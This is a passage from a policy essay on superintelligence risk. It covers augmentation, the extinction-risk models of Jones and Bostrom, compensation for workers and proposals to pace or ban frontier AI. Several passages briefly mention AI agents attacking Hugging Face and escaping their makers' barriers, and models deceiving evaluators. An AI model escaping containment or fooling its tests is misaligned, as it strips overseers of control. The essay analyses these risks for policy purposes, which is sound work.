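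So skill loss can be avoided, but only with effort that an employer may not want to pay for. Hints are slower than answers, and a hospital that made its doctors practise without AI would find fewer adenomas on practice days. Airlines accept a similar trade-off when they make pilots train in simulators, partly because regulators require it.

### Augment first, build later

The methods that might change people most are the slowest. A child from an embryo selected today would be born in 2027 and could hardly finish a doctorate before the early 2050s. Neuralink took almost three years to go from its first patient to permission for a pivotal trial, and that trial is for people with a serious illness. Meanwhile, OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on two-to-four-hour research tasks between March and October 2026. Because AI tools are themselves AI, they improve as fast as AI does but can't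 give people a lead over it.

Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want augmentation to come before superintelligence. They would have governments halt the race to superintelligence and use the time to make some people much more intelligent, so that those people could work out how to build it safely. They think today's researchers are not good enough at spotting flaws in their own ideas to work in a field where the first serious mistake could leave no chance to try again. An augmented person would also start with a human brain and human feelings, so her goals should be less alien than a machine's. Tsvi Benson-Tilson, a former researcher at MIRI, has surveyed the possible methods of augmentation and now promotes research on the genetic ones.

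A gain of four or five points would do little for this plan, and its supporters hope for much larger ones. One proposal is to grow eggs and sperm from an embryo's cells, combine them, choose the best of the new embryos and repeat the process. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that five rounds might add as many as 65 points. Researchers have bred mice from eggs grown in the laboratory, but nobody has done this safely in humans, and a genetic score that predicts well within the normal range might fail far outside it. Editing genes in adult brains would be quicker if it worked, but doctors have no way to make hundreds of edits in billions of neurons, and many of the relevant genes may act mostly before birth.

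More intelligent people might also build AI sooner. Many of the cleverest physicists of the 1940s worked on the atomic bomb, and Persson and Savulescu's warning about cleverer people with bigger weapons applies here too. The plan's supporters can reply that a halt would stop even the cleverest people from building superintelligence, but it would have to hold for decades against people better at finding ways around it. Some who object to designing children would also oppose creating a child to solve a problem her parents' generation left behind.

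The plan therefore depends much more on the halt than on augmentation. If governments could enforce a thirty-year halt, researchers of ordinary intelligence would also have that time to work on alignment. Augmentation would be worth adding if alignment is too hard for them, as Yudkowsky and Soares suspect, but without the halt it would almost certainly arrive too late.

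## Weighing the benefits against a chance of extinction

A halt long enough to make superintelligence safe would also have victims. About 170,000 people die every day, so at that rate nearly 1.9 billion would die during a thirty-year halt, some of them from diseases that a superintelligence might have cured. Andreessen counts only these deaths, but someone who thinks the risk of extinction is real, though far from certain, has to weigh the deaths against that risk.

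An economist and a philosopher have each built a mathematical model for weighing AI's benefits against a chance of extinction. The models calculate how much risk would be worth taking under different assumptions about what people value, and the answers range from none to nearly 100%. Neither model estimates how dangerous AI is, so the user has to supply that number.

### How long to run a dangerous machine

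In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones imagines an AI that makes everyone richer but might kill them all. While it runs, the average person's consumption (everything they buy and use) grows at a rate g of 10% a year, compared with about 2% in the United States over the past 150 years. Each year of use also carries a chance δ of extinction, which he first sets at 1%, a number he says he made up. Society chooses how many years, T, to run the AI. If humanity survives, consumption then stays permanently at the level it has reached.

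The best choice of T follows in four steps:

1. The chance of surviving T years is e^(−δT), and consumption grows from c₀ to c = c₀e^(gT).
2. Let u(c) be the well-being a person gets from consuming c each year, with death counted as zero. The aim is to make e^(−δT) × u(c) as large as possible.
3. Running the AI slightly longer lowers the chance of survival at the rate δ. It raises well-being at the rate g × c × u′(c)/u(c), where u′(c) is the extra well-being from a little more consumption.
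4. Society should stop when the two rates are equal, which happens when u(c)/(c × u′(c)) = g/δ.

Jones calls the left-hand side v(c), the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. Studies of how much Americans will pay to avoid small risks of death put a year of life at about $250,000, and average consumption is about $40,000, so v is now about 6. Since g/δ is 10, society should run the AI until v reaches 10.

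The value of a year of life rises as people get richer, because another purchase adds less to a rich person's life than another year would. How fast it rises depends on γ, which sets how quickly extra consumption loses value. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, and u and v both equal 6 + ln c, where c is consumption relative to today's and ln is the natural logarithm. They reach 10 when ln c is 4, which makes consumption about 55 times as high as today. That takes 40 years at 10% growth a year, and the chance of surviving those years is e^(−0.4), or 67%. With these numbers, becoming about 55 times richer is worth a one-in-three chance of extinction.

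If γ is 2, well-being is 7 − 1/c and v is 7c − 1. Since v reaches 10 when c is 11/7, or about 1.57, society should switch the AI off after four and a half years.

| γ | Years of use | Consumption compared with today | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

The results differ so much because well-being has a ceiling when γ is above 1. With γ at 2, well-being is 6 today and can never exceed 7. Even infinite wealth would therefore raise it by only a sixth, while extinction would reduce it to zero.

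If δ is 2% instead of 1%, g/δ falls to 5, which is below the current v of 6. The average American should then never switch the AI on, whichever value of γ in the table is right. This change in δ reduces the recommended use from forty years to zero, and no expert today could detect it.

The model also implies that people should disagree about running the AI, depending on how much they consume. With γ at 2, someone who consumes half the American average has a v of 2.5, so she would gain from running the AI for a while even at a 2% yearly risk. Someone who consumes twice the average has a v of 13 and should refuse even at 1%. By this reasoning, wealthy investors should be among the most cautious people in the debate. Many are not, presumably because they think the risk is much smaller or expect a larger share of the gains.

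### When AI also makes people live longer

Jones's second model adds medical gains from AI. The risk of extinction now comes only once, when society first uses the AI, and Jones looks for the largest risk at which using it would still be worthwhile. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, so life expectancy is 100 years. With AI, consumption grows by 10% a year, and the death rate may also fall by half, which would raise life expectancy to 200 years.

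The model adds up everyone's well-being over time but gives later years less weight. The weight falls by 1% a year, and deaths remove another 1% of people, so the combined rate, r, is 2%. With γ at 2, the total comes to 7/r − 1/(r + g):

- **Without AI:** 7/0.02 − 1/0.04 = 325.
- **With faster growth only:** 7/0.02 − 1/0.12 = 341.7.
- **With faster growth and half as many deaths:** r falls to 1.5%, and 7/0.015 − 1/0.115 = 458.

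Using the AI is worthwhile if the total with AI, multiplied by the chance of survival, is more than 325, the total without it. If AI only speeds up growth, the highest acceptable risk of extinction is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%. If it also halves the number of deaths, the highest acceptable risk is 1 − 325/458, or 29%.

Faster growth can only shrink the second term of the formula, which was already small. Even infinite consumption on the first day, which would eliminate that term, would raise the cut-off only from 4.9% to 7.1%. A lower death rate increases the first term, because people have more years to enjoy what they already value. Jones describes longer life and extinction as "in the same units", so the gain from longer life isn't capped the way the gain from extra consumption is. The pattern is even stronger with γ at 3, where halving the death rate raises the cut-off from 1.9% to 26.5%.

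Andreessen's promise of almost free goods therefore justifies much less risk than Amodei's promise of better medicine. But the medical gain in the model is very large, and much longer lifespans are among Amodei's less certain hopes.

Giving the future more weight makes people more careful if AI brings no medical gain, because extinction would destroy more of what they value. With infinite consumption and γ at 2, the cut-off falls from 7.1% to 3.1% when Jones reduces the discounting. But if AI also halves the death rate, reducing the discounting makes people less careful, and the cut-off rises from 30% to 91%.

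This happens because the birth rate in the model stays the same when people live longer, so the population ends up much larger. Jones gives a simpler example in which the same number of people are born each year and each lives twice as long. The population doubles, and someone who wants as much total well-being as possible would accept up to a 50% risk of extinction for that. The example assumes the world can support the extra people. If it could support only a fixed number, longer lives would mean fewer births, and total well-being would not rise. The 91% is therefore poor evidence that people who care about the distant future should put it at risk.

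Both models treat the risk as fixed, although spending money might reduce it. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones pointed out that the United States in effect gave up about 4% of its output during the COVID-19 pandemic to deal with a risk of death of roughly 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least that large. He concluded that spending at least 1% of national output a year could be justified, even for someone who gives no weight to future generations.

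A rough calculation shows why the sum is so large. American estimates usually value a life at about $10 million, so removing a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual US GDP per person. A programme that only halved the risk would be worth $50,000 each, or $5,000 a year for ten years. However, nobody knows how much a given amount of spending would reduce the risk.

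### Risky surgery

Critics of the AI companies often compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette, which a sensible person declines to play. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, instead compares it to a risky operation for a patient with severe heart disease. The operation might kill her, but without it the disease will. Bostrom argues that everyone alive today is in her position, because we are all going to die of something and superintelligence might cure it.

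He takes a person-affecting view, which counts only people who already exist. They have about 40 years left on average, since global life expectancy is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. He supposes that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. About 0.07% of such people die each year, and at that rate a person would live another 1,400 years or so on average (1/0.0007).

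If launching superintelligence has a chance x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true whenever x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If life afterwards were also twice as good, the threshold would rise to 98.6%, and if it were ten times as good, to 99.7%.

Nearly all of this depends on ending ageing. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the comparison would be between 60 years and 40, and the threshold would fall to 1 − 40/60, or 33%. That is still high, and it would rise to 67% if all 60 years were twice as good. But a patient who expected to gain 20 years from surgery would accept much less risk than one who expected to gain 1,360.

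### How long to wait for a better surgeon

The patient may also be better off waiting until surgeons have improved. Bostrom therefore assumes that safety research reduces the risk over time and asks when to launch superintelligence.

Let m₀ be the yearly chance of dying now (1/40, or 2.5%) and m₁ the chance after a successful launch (1/1,400). Let P be the risk of extinction at launch, which falls at a yearly rate k. The gains and losses from waiting a little longer are easiest to compare as fractions of the 1,400 years at stake:

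- Waiting gains kP, because the launch becomes safer, and also m₁, for the time people live through in the meantime.
- Waiting costs m₀(1 − P), the chance that a person dies before a launch that would have succeeded.

Waiting gains as much as it loses when the risk of extinction is P = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + k). If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, k is about 0.105 and this break-even risk is 19%. Suppose the risk starts at 20%. A year's research would cut it by two percentage points, but each person would have a 2.5% chance of dying that year, and an immediate launch would have had an 80% chance of saving them. The delay would therefore also take two points off each person's chance of survival (2.5% × 80%). Waiting gains almost nothing, even though an immediate launch would have a 20% chance of killing everyone.

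*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives waiting times for many combinations of risk and progress, first treating all years as equally valuable and then discounting each year by 3% relative to the one before:

| Risk at the start | Yearly fall in risk | Best wait, no discounting | Best wait, 3% discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | None | Launch at once | Launch at once |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years |
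| 50% | None | Launch at once | Never launch |
| 50% | 1% | Launch at once | 29 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| 50% | 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 1% | 14.3 years | 75.8 years |

Without discounting, most of the waits are short. If research is fast, the risk soon becomes low enough to stop waiting. If research is very slow, people die during the wait while the risk falls only a little.

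Discounting matters most when progress on safety is slow. At a discount rate of 3% a year, 1,400 expected years are worth about 33 years today, and 40 expected years are worth about 18. The highest extinction risk at which launching now is better than never launching then falls from 97% to about 44%. If the risk is 50% and nobody can reduce it, the best choice therefore changes from launching at once to never launching. Someone who discounts future years at this rate can reach the opposite conclusion from Bostrom's simplest model without disputing any of his facts.

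Most people also don't value their thousandth year as much as their next one. Few would accept a coin toss that doubled their remaining life on heads and killed them on tails. Bostrom adds this kind of risk aversion to a version of the model with 3% discounting, in which life after a successful launch is twice as good. If the risk starts at 50% and safety progress cuts it by 10% a year, risk aversion lengthens the best wait from 6.7 years to 8.4. Even after that longer wait, launching would carry a 21% chance of extinction.

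The models also assume that only superintelligence could greatly extend people's lives. If less dangerous AI or ordinary research raised remaining life expectancy to 200 years, people would have more to lose from extinction. With 3% discounting, the highest extinction risk that would justify launching at once would fall from 44% to about 12%. Bostrom agrees that such a breakthrough would justify waiting longer and works through some examples, but he doesn't estimate how likely it is. One critic of the paper objected that extending life by these other means is the most reasonable alternative to gambling on superintelligence and belongs in the main calculation.

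### Fast to AGI, then a pause

Bostrom advises reaching AGI quickly and then pausing before using it widely, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI exists, because researchers will then be able to study the system itself, and the system may help them.

In one of his scenarios, AGI is already available, and the risk falls at 70% a year for about four months, at 25% a year for the next year, and much more slowly after that. The first two periods together would cut a 20% risk to about 10%. The best pause is 1.3 years if the risk starts at 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years if it starts at 80% or more. If it starts at 1%, there should be no pause. Tests could improve on any fixed pause, since developers could launch early if the system kept passing and wait longer if it failed.

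This advice relies on an assumption about when safety research is most productive, and the rates are Bostrom's guesses. He could be right that studying a real AGI would teach researchers more than studying its predecessors. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face got past the barriers their makers had built around them, and a much more capable system might do the same while researchers studied it. The pause would also come when the leading company had most to gain from ending it. Bostrom says that tests are useful only if the people in charge let the results change their decision. He adds that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, partly because a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

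### Whether anyone should call 97% acceptable

The title of Bostrom's table of thresholds calls them "acceptable" risks. A reader on the forum LessWrong responded by imagining that somebody could give 3% of the world's people 1,400 more years of life by killing the other 97%. If a lottery decided who lived, everyone's life expectancy before the draw would be 42 years, slightly better than 40. Almost nobody would accept this, although each person's odds are the same as in a launch with a 97% chance of killing everyone. The reader thought the launch was worse, because the lottery would leave some people alive to have children.

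In the discussion following *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom replied that the model shows only that launching superintelligence raises life expectancy at risks up to 97%. He said it would be misleading to conclude that such a risk is acceptable, because the model leaves out much that matters, including fairness. He added that killing a random set of people may be wrong in a way that allowing technology to advance is not.

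His point about life expectancy is correct, and anyone who quotes the 97% should mention it too. The distinction between killing and allowing is less convincing here, because a company that launched a system knowing it would probably kill everyone would be doing more than allowing technology to advance.

Jones's models treat a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, because either gives each person a 10% chance of dying. He acknowledges that many people feel the two are different, and that this could justify more caution than his cut-offs reflect.

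The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the best-known argument that human extinction is much worse than a catastrophe that leaves some survivors. In 1984 he compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. He thought most people would see a bigger difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars. Parfit believed the difference between the two wars was bigger, because the surviving 1% could rebuild and their descendants might live on Earth for another billion years. When Stefan Schubert and colleagues asked the public similar questions in 2019, most people did not at first judge extinction to be uniquely bad, but most did once they were told that the future would otherwise be extremely good.

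The models also leave out other outcomes. They value death at zero and include nothing worse, though a dictator with a superintelligence could make many lives worse than death. Bostrom also notes that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everybody, in which case people could tolerate a higher chance of misalignment than his thresholds suggest.

### The patient who never agreed

Unlike a heart patient offered an operation, nobody could refuse the launch of a superintelligence, and people would have very different reasons for wanting to. Without discounting, even a child with 70 years ahead of her has a risk threshold of 95%. With 3% discounting, hers falls to about 31%, while that of an old man with eight years left is about 80%. Bostrom accepts that the old, the sick and the poor have more reason to hurry, and argues that giving priority to the worst off therefore favours an earlier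 launch. This assumes that they would receive the treatment, since anyone who would not has no medical reason to accept any risk.

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, calls it shockingly elitist that Bostrom's paper doesn't mention consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes the most momentous action in history, though he doesn't ask for unanimous agreement, which would amount to a ban. He also doubts that ordinary people share the preferences in Bostrom's model. He expects most people would reject even a 1% risk of dying in 2030 in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000.

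Bostrom replied to a similar complaint from another critic that a patient makes the final decision about surgery but can still use an analysis of the risks, and that people can study the effects of different choices without settling who should choose. This is a fair defence of writing the paper, but it doesn't answer Häggström's complaint about who gets to act on the analysis, since a surgeon who calculates that an operation would lengthen a patient's life still needs the patient's consent.

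However, requiring consent could let a majority that preferred to wait decide for a dying minority that did not, and the delay would harm that minority. Häggström's rule requires permission to launch and treats waiting as the default. This is reasonable when only the launch could kill everyone, but people who expect to die during the wait may not see waiting as neutral.

### People who do not exist yet

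Häggström's other main objection is that Bostrom considers only people alive now. He calls this a "deniability clause", because it lets Bostrom publish an argument for haste while disowning the conclusion. Another critic pointed out that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's future on any small hope of immortality, and we might not be here if they had.

Bostrom says he doesn't think the person-affecting view is the whole truth. He treats it as one of several ethical theories that each get some influence in a "moral parliament". He says he left an impersonal analysis for later because the paper was already too long.

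He had written about the impersonal view much earlier. His 2003 article *Astronomical Waste* first argues for haste, because if people could one day settle other galaxies, every second of delay would lose the energy of countless stars and the enormous number of happy lives it could have supported. But those galaxies will last for billions of years, so even a long delay would lose only a tiny fraction of the total, whereas extinction would lose everything. He calculated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years. In the same article, he noted that the conclusion would be different for someone who cared only about existing people, since they would die during the wait.

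The waiting rule gives very different results under the two views. On an impersonal view, the main reason not to delay is the chance that something else wipes out humanity first, rather than the chance that any one person dies. Suppose that chance is 0.1% a year and a successful superintelligence would remove it. Setting m₀ to 0.1% and m₁ to zero, the rule is to launch when the risk from AI has fallen to about 0.9%. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, that takes 29 years. On the person-affecting view, the same facts led to a wait of eight months and a risk of 19%.

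Few people hold either view in a pure form. Bostrom argues that governments act more as if they care about present citizens than about everyone who might ever live, since they spend far more on the living than on storing nuclear waste safely. But people can care less about future generations and still care whether there are any. Most parents would be horrified to learn that their grandchildren's generation would be the last, even if everyone in it lived comfortably.

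Another reader of the paper calculated what would happen if people gave up 10% of their own life expectancy for the sake of later generations. He assumed a starting risk of 20% that shrinks by a tenth each year. The purely selfish choice is then to launch after eight months, at a risk of about 19%, which gives a life expectancy of 1,120 years. If people settled for 1,008 years, they could wait 11 years, and the risk at launch would be about 6%. This modest sacrifice would remove two thirds of the danger, so the case for launching quickly is strong only for someone who would refuse to make it.

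### How much haste the models justify

Neither model supports building superintelligence without reservation. In Jones's model, the average American should leave the AI switched off if it carries a 2% yearly risk of extinction. Bostrom recommends a pause in most of his scenarios, even though he counts only the people who stand to gain from haste. Launching without delay is best when the risk is already very low or when waiting would hardly reduce it, and the technologists who want maximum speed have not shown that either is true.

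The models count against a permanent ban for anyone who holds a person-affecting view and expects superintelligence to end ageing, but much depends on that expectation. The median answers of 5% and 10% in the 2023 survey of AI researchers are above Jones's cut-off of 4.9% for faster growth alone and well below his 29% for growth with a halved death rate. Justifying risks of that size requires good evidence that superintelligence would greatly lengthen life and that safer research could not do so soon.

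Even if the expected gains exceeded the expected losses, extinction would not be a transition cost. The models weigh the centuries people would gain if the launch succeeded against the lives they would lose if it failed. Only one of these outcomes would happen, so the gains could never make up for the loss.

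## Who bears the costs, and what can be done about them

A government can compensate people who lose their jobs to AI with money from those who gain from the same change. Taking job losses seriously therefore means working out who will pay the workers. Nobody could compensate the victims of an extinction, so a catastrophe of that kind has to be prevented.

### Could pay and does pay

Economists use two tests to decide whether a change is an improvement. A change passes the Kaldor-Hicks test if the winners gain enough that they could compensate the losers and still be better off. It passes the Pareto test only if it makes somebody better off and nobody worse off.

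Suppose AI saves an insurer's owners and customers $1 million a year, and ten claims clerks each lose $40,000 a year because of it. The savings exceed the clerks' combined loss of $400,000, so the change passes the Kaldor-Hicks test whether or not anyone compensates them. If nobody does, it fails the Pareto test. If a tax takes $450,000 of the savings and a tenth of that goes on administration, each clerk receives $40,500. Everyone is then better off, and the change passes both tests.

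People who call AI a net benefit usually mean that it passes the first test. Whether it passes the second depends on politics, and the China shock is a discouraging precedent. Autor, Dorn and Hanson estimated in 2013 that every extra $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker cut local wage income by about $550 a year per working-age adult, while government payments rose by only about $58 per person. Most of that $58 came through medical, retirement and disability benefits, and less than a dollar came from Trade Adjustment Assistance, the programme Congress created for workers hurt by imports.

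### Retraining, wage insurance and cash

Trade Adjustment Assistance, which began in 1962, paid for workers' retraining and for longer unemployment benefits while they trained. A 2012 evaluation by Peter Schochet and colleagues compared participants with similar unemployed workers and found that participants still earned about $3,300 less in the fourth year. But people may have joined the programme because their prospects were already worse.

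In 2018 the economist Benjamin Hyman got around this problem by comparing workers who got in with similar workers who didn't. He could do this because government investigators decided which groups of workers qualified, some investigators were stricter than others, and chance largely determined which one handled a case. Workers who got in gave up about $10,000 in income while training but earned about $50,000 more in total over ten years. By the tenth year, they were no longer earning more than the others.

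This is a real benefit, but it doesn't cover the full loss. A long-serving worker who lost $10,000 a year, as in the Pennsylvania example, would lose $100,000 over the same ten years. The programme stopped accepting new groups of workers after Congress let its authority lapse in July 2022.

Wage insurance pays people who take a new job for less than they used to earn. Under TAA, workers aged 50 or over could receive half the difference for up to two years, usually up to a total of $10,000. Someone who went from $44,000 a year to $34,000 would get $5,000 a year. Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared workers who had lost their jobs just before and just after turning 50. Those who qualified found work sooner and earned more over the following years, and the researchers estimated that the scheme paid for itself through higher tax revenue and lower benefit payments. A randomised trial in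 Canada in the 1990s offered people a more generous supplement if they found full-time work quickly, but this only slightly increased the number who did.

Cash can help people even if they don't find a job. In the largest American trial, which Altman helped to fund, the research group OpenResearch gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years and compared them with 2,000 who received $50 a month. Those who received the larger sum worked one to two hours less a week. They were still much better off financially, but they did not find better jobs, and an early improvement in their mental health faded. Finland gave 2,000 unemployed people €560 a month for two years, whether or not they found work. They worked about six days more in the second year than the comparison group and were more satisfied with their lives, though a change in the benefit rules makes the employment result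 hard to interpret.

These trials are good evidence that people given a modest income don't stop working, but not about a society where most people can't find well-paid work, because participants knew the money would end and lived among people who still had jobs. Paying $1,000 a month to all 260 million or so American adults would also cost far more than a trial, at about $3.1 trillion a year, or roughly a tenth of national output.

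### Income without work

Retraining and wage insurance help only if there are other jobs to go to. If AI could do most work, people would need an income from somewhere else, and the obvious source is the wealth AI produces.

In *The Great Workplace Transition fails without new economic systems*, Ben Goertzel, who runs the AI company SingularityNet, looks forward to a world where nobody has to work to survive, but warns of a "lost generation" of mid-career workers on the way there. He wants safety nets in place first and thinks the danger is greatest in poor countries, where safety nets are weakest. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, proposes income support, capital accounts or redistribution through taxes if AI replaces workers for good, according to a summary by BestHub.

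A capital account would give each citizen a share in companies, so that people received dividends in addition to wages or in place of them. In 2021 Altman proposed a national version in *Moore's Law for Everything*. The government would take 2.5% of the value of large companies each year, payable in shares, and 2.5% of the value of private land. He estimated that this could give every American adult about $13,500 a year within a decade.

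A tax on computing would raise money directly from the machines that replaced workers. It would also make useful AI more expensive, and companies could avoid it by moving their data centres abroad. Public ownership of AI companies would let citizens share in the profits without a new tax, but a government that owned part of a company would have a financial reason not to slow it down.

All of these schemes would work only as long as the people with power allowed them to. Alaska has paid its residents a dividend from its oil fund since 1982. When oil revenue fell in 2016, the governor cut the payment by about half, to $1,022, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. Alaskans could at least vote against him, but their votes might matter less if the state no longer needed their work.

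Shares in people's own names would be harder to take away than an annual payment, but they would still leave out most of the world. If the United States taxed American AI companies and paid every American, a call-centre worker in Manila who lost her job to AI would receive nothing. AI could therefore pass the Pareto test in one country while leaving many people in another worse off.

### Harm that nobody can repay

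The law usually discourages dangerous behaviour by making people pay for the damage they do. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei wants AI companies to remain liable even if they follow new safety rules. But a company can't pay more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit is a weaker deterrent when the damage could far exceed the company's assets. It doesn't deter a company from risking human extinction, because no court would remain to hear the case.

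That leaves prevention, which may mean moving more slowly while people find out how dangerous a technology is. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), Acemoglu and Todd Lensman worked out when this makes sense. In their model, a new technology is more productive than the old one and keeps improving, but it might cause a disaster. If it does, some industries that have adopted it can't switch back. The longer people go without a disaster, the more confident they become that there won't be one. The best policy in the model is to adopt the technology slowly at first and then faster.

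They also found that the faster a technology improves, the more slowly society should adopt it, provided that the possible harm grows with the technology's productivity. Suppose, for example, that an industry would gain $1 million by adopting AI a year early, but with a 3% chance of a disaster during that year that would lock it into losing $1 million a year forever.

- If the losses stay constant, they are worth $20 million today at a discount rate of 5%. The expected loss is 3% of that, or $600,000, so the industry should adopt AI early.
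- If the losses grow by 3% a year as AI improves, they are worth $50 million today. The expected loss is then $1.5 million, so the industry should wait.
- If several years pass safely and people lower the chance of disaster from 3% to 1%, the expected loss falls to $500,000 and the industry should go ahead.

Companies left to themselves would adopt the technology too quickly, because other people would bear part of the harm. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore consider taxes on its use and rules that keep it out of the riskiest industries until people know more.

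In their basic model, people learn about the danger just by waiting. If people could learn only by using the technology, some early use would be more valuable. The model is about adoption, so it leaves out accidents during testing, such as the attack on Hugging Face. It also assumes that the economy can carry on after a disaster, and the case for caution is stronger if it might not.

### The case against slowing down

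President Trump has been the most powerful opponent of a slowdown. In September, two days after Amodei, Altman and Musk asked the industry to slow down, he told journalists that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). His main reason is competition with China (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*), and his allies consider the safety warnings exaggerated or self-serving. He said all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT" (CBS News, 2026, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*).

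He repeated his position at a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, calling AI "almost completely good, but it's got some bad elements". Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) reports that he then opposed "globalist" regulation, a position that would leave room for national rules, but Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* reports that he opposed "robust" regulation, which would leave much less room. Both report that he promised not to let anyone "control and stifle" the technology.

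But his administration has accepted some precautions. An executive order in June asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before releasing them (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which each company promises internal controls, outside auditors and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and can't be enforced in court. The Associated Press described it as an agreement by the companies to police themselves.

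Someone could accept all of this and still want AI developed as fast as possible, because testing a finished model doesn't slow the development of the next one. The argument for speed depends mostly on the claim that China would otherwise take the lead.

### Pacing the frontier

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a request called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and legal tools for slowing automated AI research. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they wanted to be able to slow down later and did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Leo Gao of OpenAI, one of the signatories, went further. He compared the coming "intelligence explosion" to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and said that people must coordinate to survive it, according to Axios' *AI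 labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

The companies are in the same position as the two job candidates who both buy the height drug. Each would prefer that everyone slowed down, but would lose ground by slowing down alone. The idea of solving this by agreement predates the present alarm. Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* proposes that a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stop certain work and tell its rivals, who would then stop similar work until the danger has been dealt with.

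In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would let independent evaluators work inside them, democratic governments and the industry would jointly control the pace of development, and the United States would cooperate with China on safety while keeping its restrictions on chip exports. OpenAI had already paused some training after the attack on Hugging Face, and later in September it stopped training and testing its most capable models.

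On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. He called stopping altogether "infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and because he thinks companies can build it safely, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. But he no longer thinks companies can regulate themselves. Diario TI lists five elements that he wants in a law for the leading developers:

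- Companies would assess the risks whenever they start training a new model or using it internally.
- Government agencies or licensed testers would examine models, and regulators could block their training, use or release.
- Outside evaluators would have nearly the same access as employees.
- Companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successor, except for safety work.
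- Regulators would stop models that passed certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety.

The waiting period is the most direct attempt to limit recursive self-improvement. If a company completes four cycles a year by using each new model to start on the next one immediately, adding a 90-day wait to every cycle would cut that to two. The wait would have much less effect on a company that already takes a year to develop each model.

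The limits on superintelligence that Altman and Brockman proposed on the same day would work similarly. Before passing each of a series of capability thresholds, developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards, beginning with the ability to monitor what a model does. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that OpenAI wants common standards partly because its own pause in September put it at a disadvantage. OpenAI suggested measuring capability partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A perplexity of four means that the model is as uncertain as someone choosing between four equally likely options. Perplexity is convenient because companies can calculate it for any language model, but it doesn't show whether a model can break into a computer or deceive its evaluators.

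Critics doubt the value of the voluntary measures. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or can check when training begins. The company also kept releasing products, and its shares rose on the day of the announcement. But the delay was probably real, because Anthropic had mentioned a delay of more than a month in an October legal filing for investors, where a false statement could be costly. The better objection is that Anthropic alone decides when the delay should end, a problem Amodei's proposed law would address.

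Mowshowitz's more basic objection, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, is that Amodei asserts without argument that the right choices can make the risks very small. If Amodei is wrong, a slower pace would only postpone the disaster. The evaluators he wants could help show whether he is right. By early December, OpenAI had agreed to admit some form of embedded evaluator, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #197*.

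### Forbidding it

Some people don't want companies to develop superintelligence at any pace. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, responded to Amodei's second essay by calling for a permanent ban on AI too powerful for humans to control. He and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to impose one, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

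The international agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues shows what enforcing a ban might involve. It would prohibit AI training that used more than 10²⁴ calculations in total and require approval above 10²². Some existing models already exceed the limit. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations to train. Nobody outside a monitored facility could have more than the equivalent of 16 H100 AI chips, which together would have cost about $500,000 in 2025.

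Limits on chips would not be enough, because better methods let developers do more with the same number of calculations. The agreement would therefore also restrict some research. Inspectors would interview researchers and protect whistleblowers, and governments could sanction countries that refused to take part. Scher and colleagues set the limits low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model. Amodei prefers limits based on what a model can do, which would interfere less with harmless AI but require tests that a deceptive model can't fool.

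A ban would postpone any medical benefits and require a good deal of surveillance, although inspecting a few large data centres is much less intrusive than watching everybody.

### How a pause could backfire

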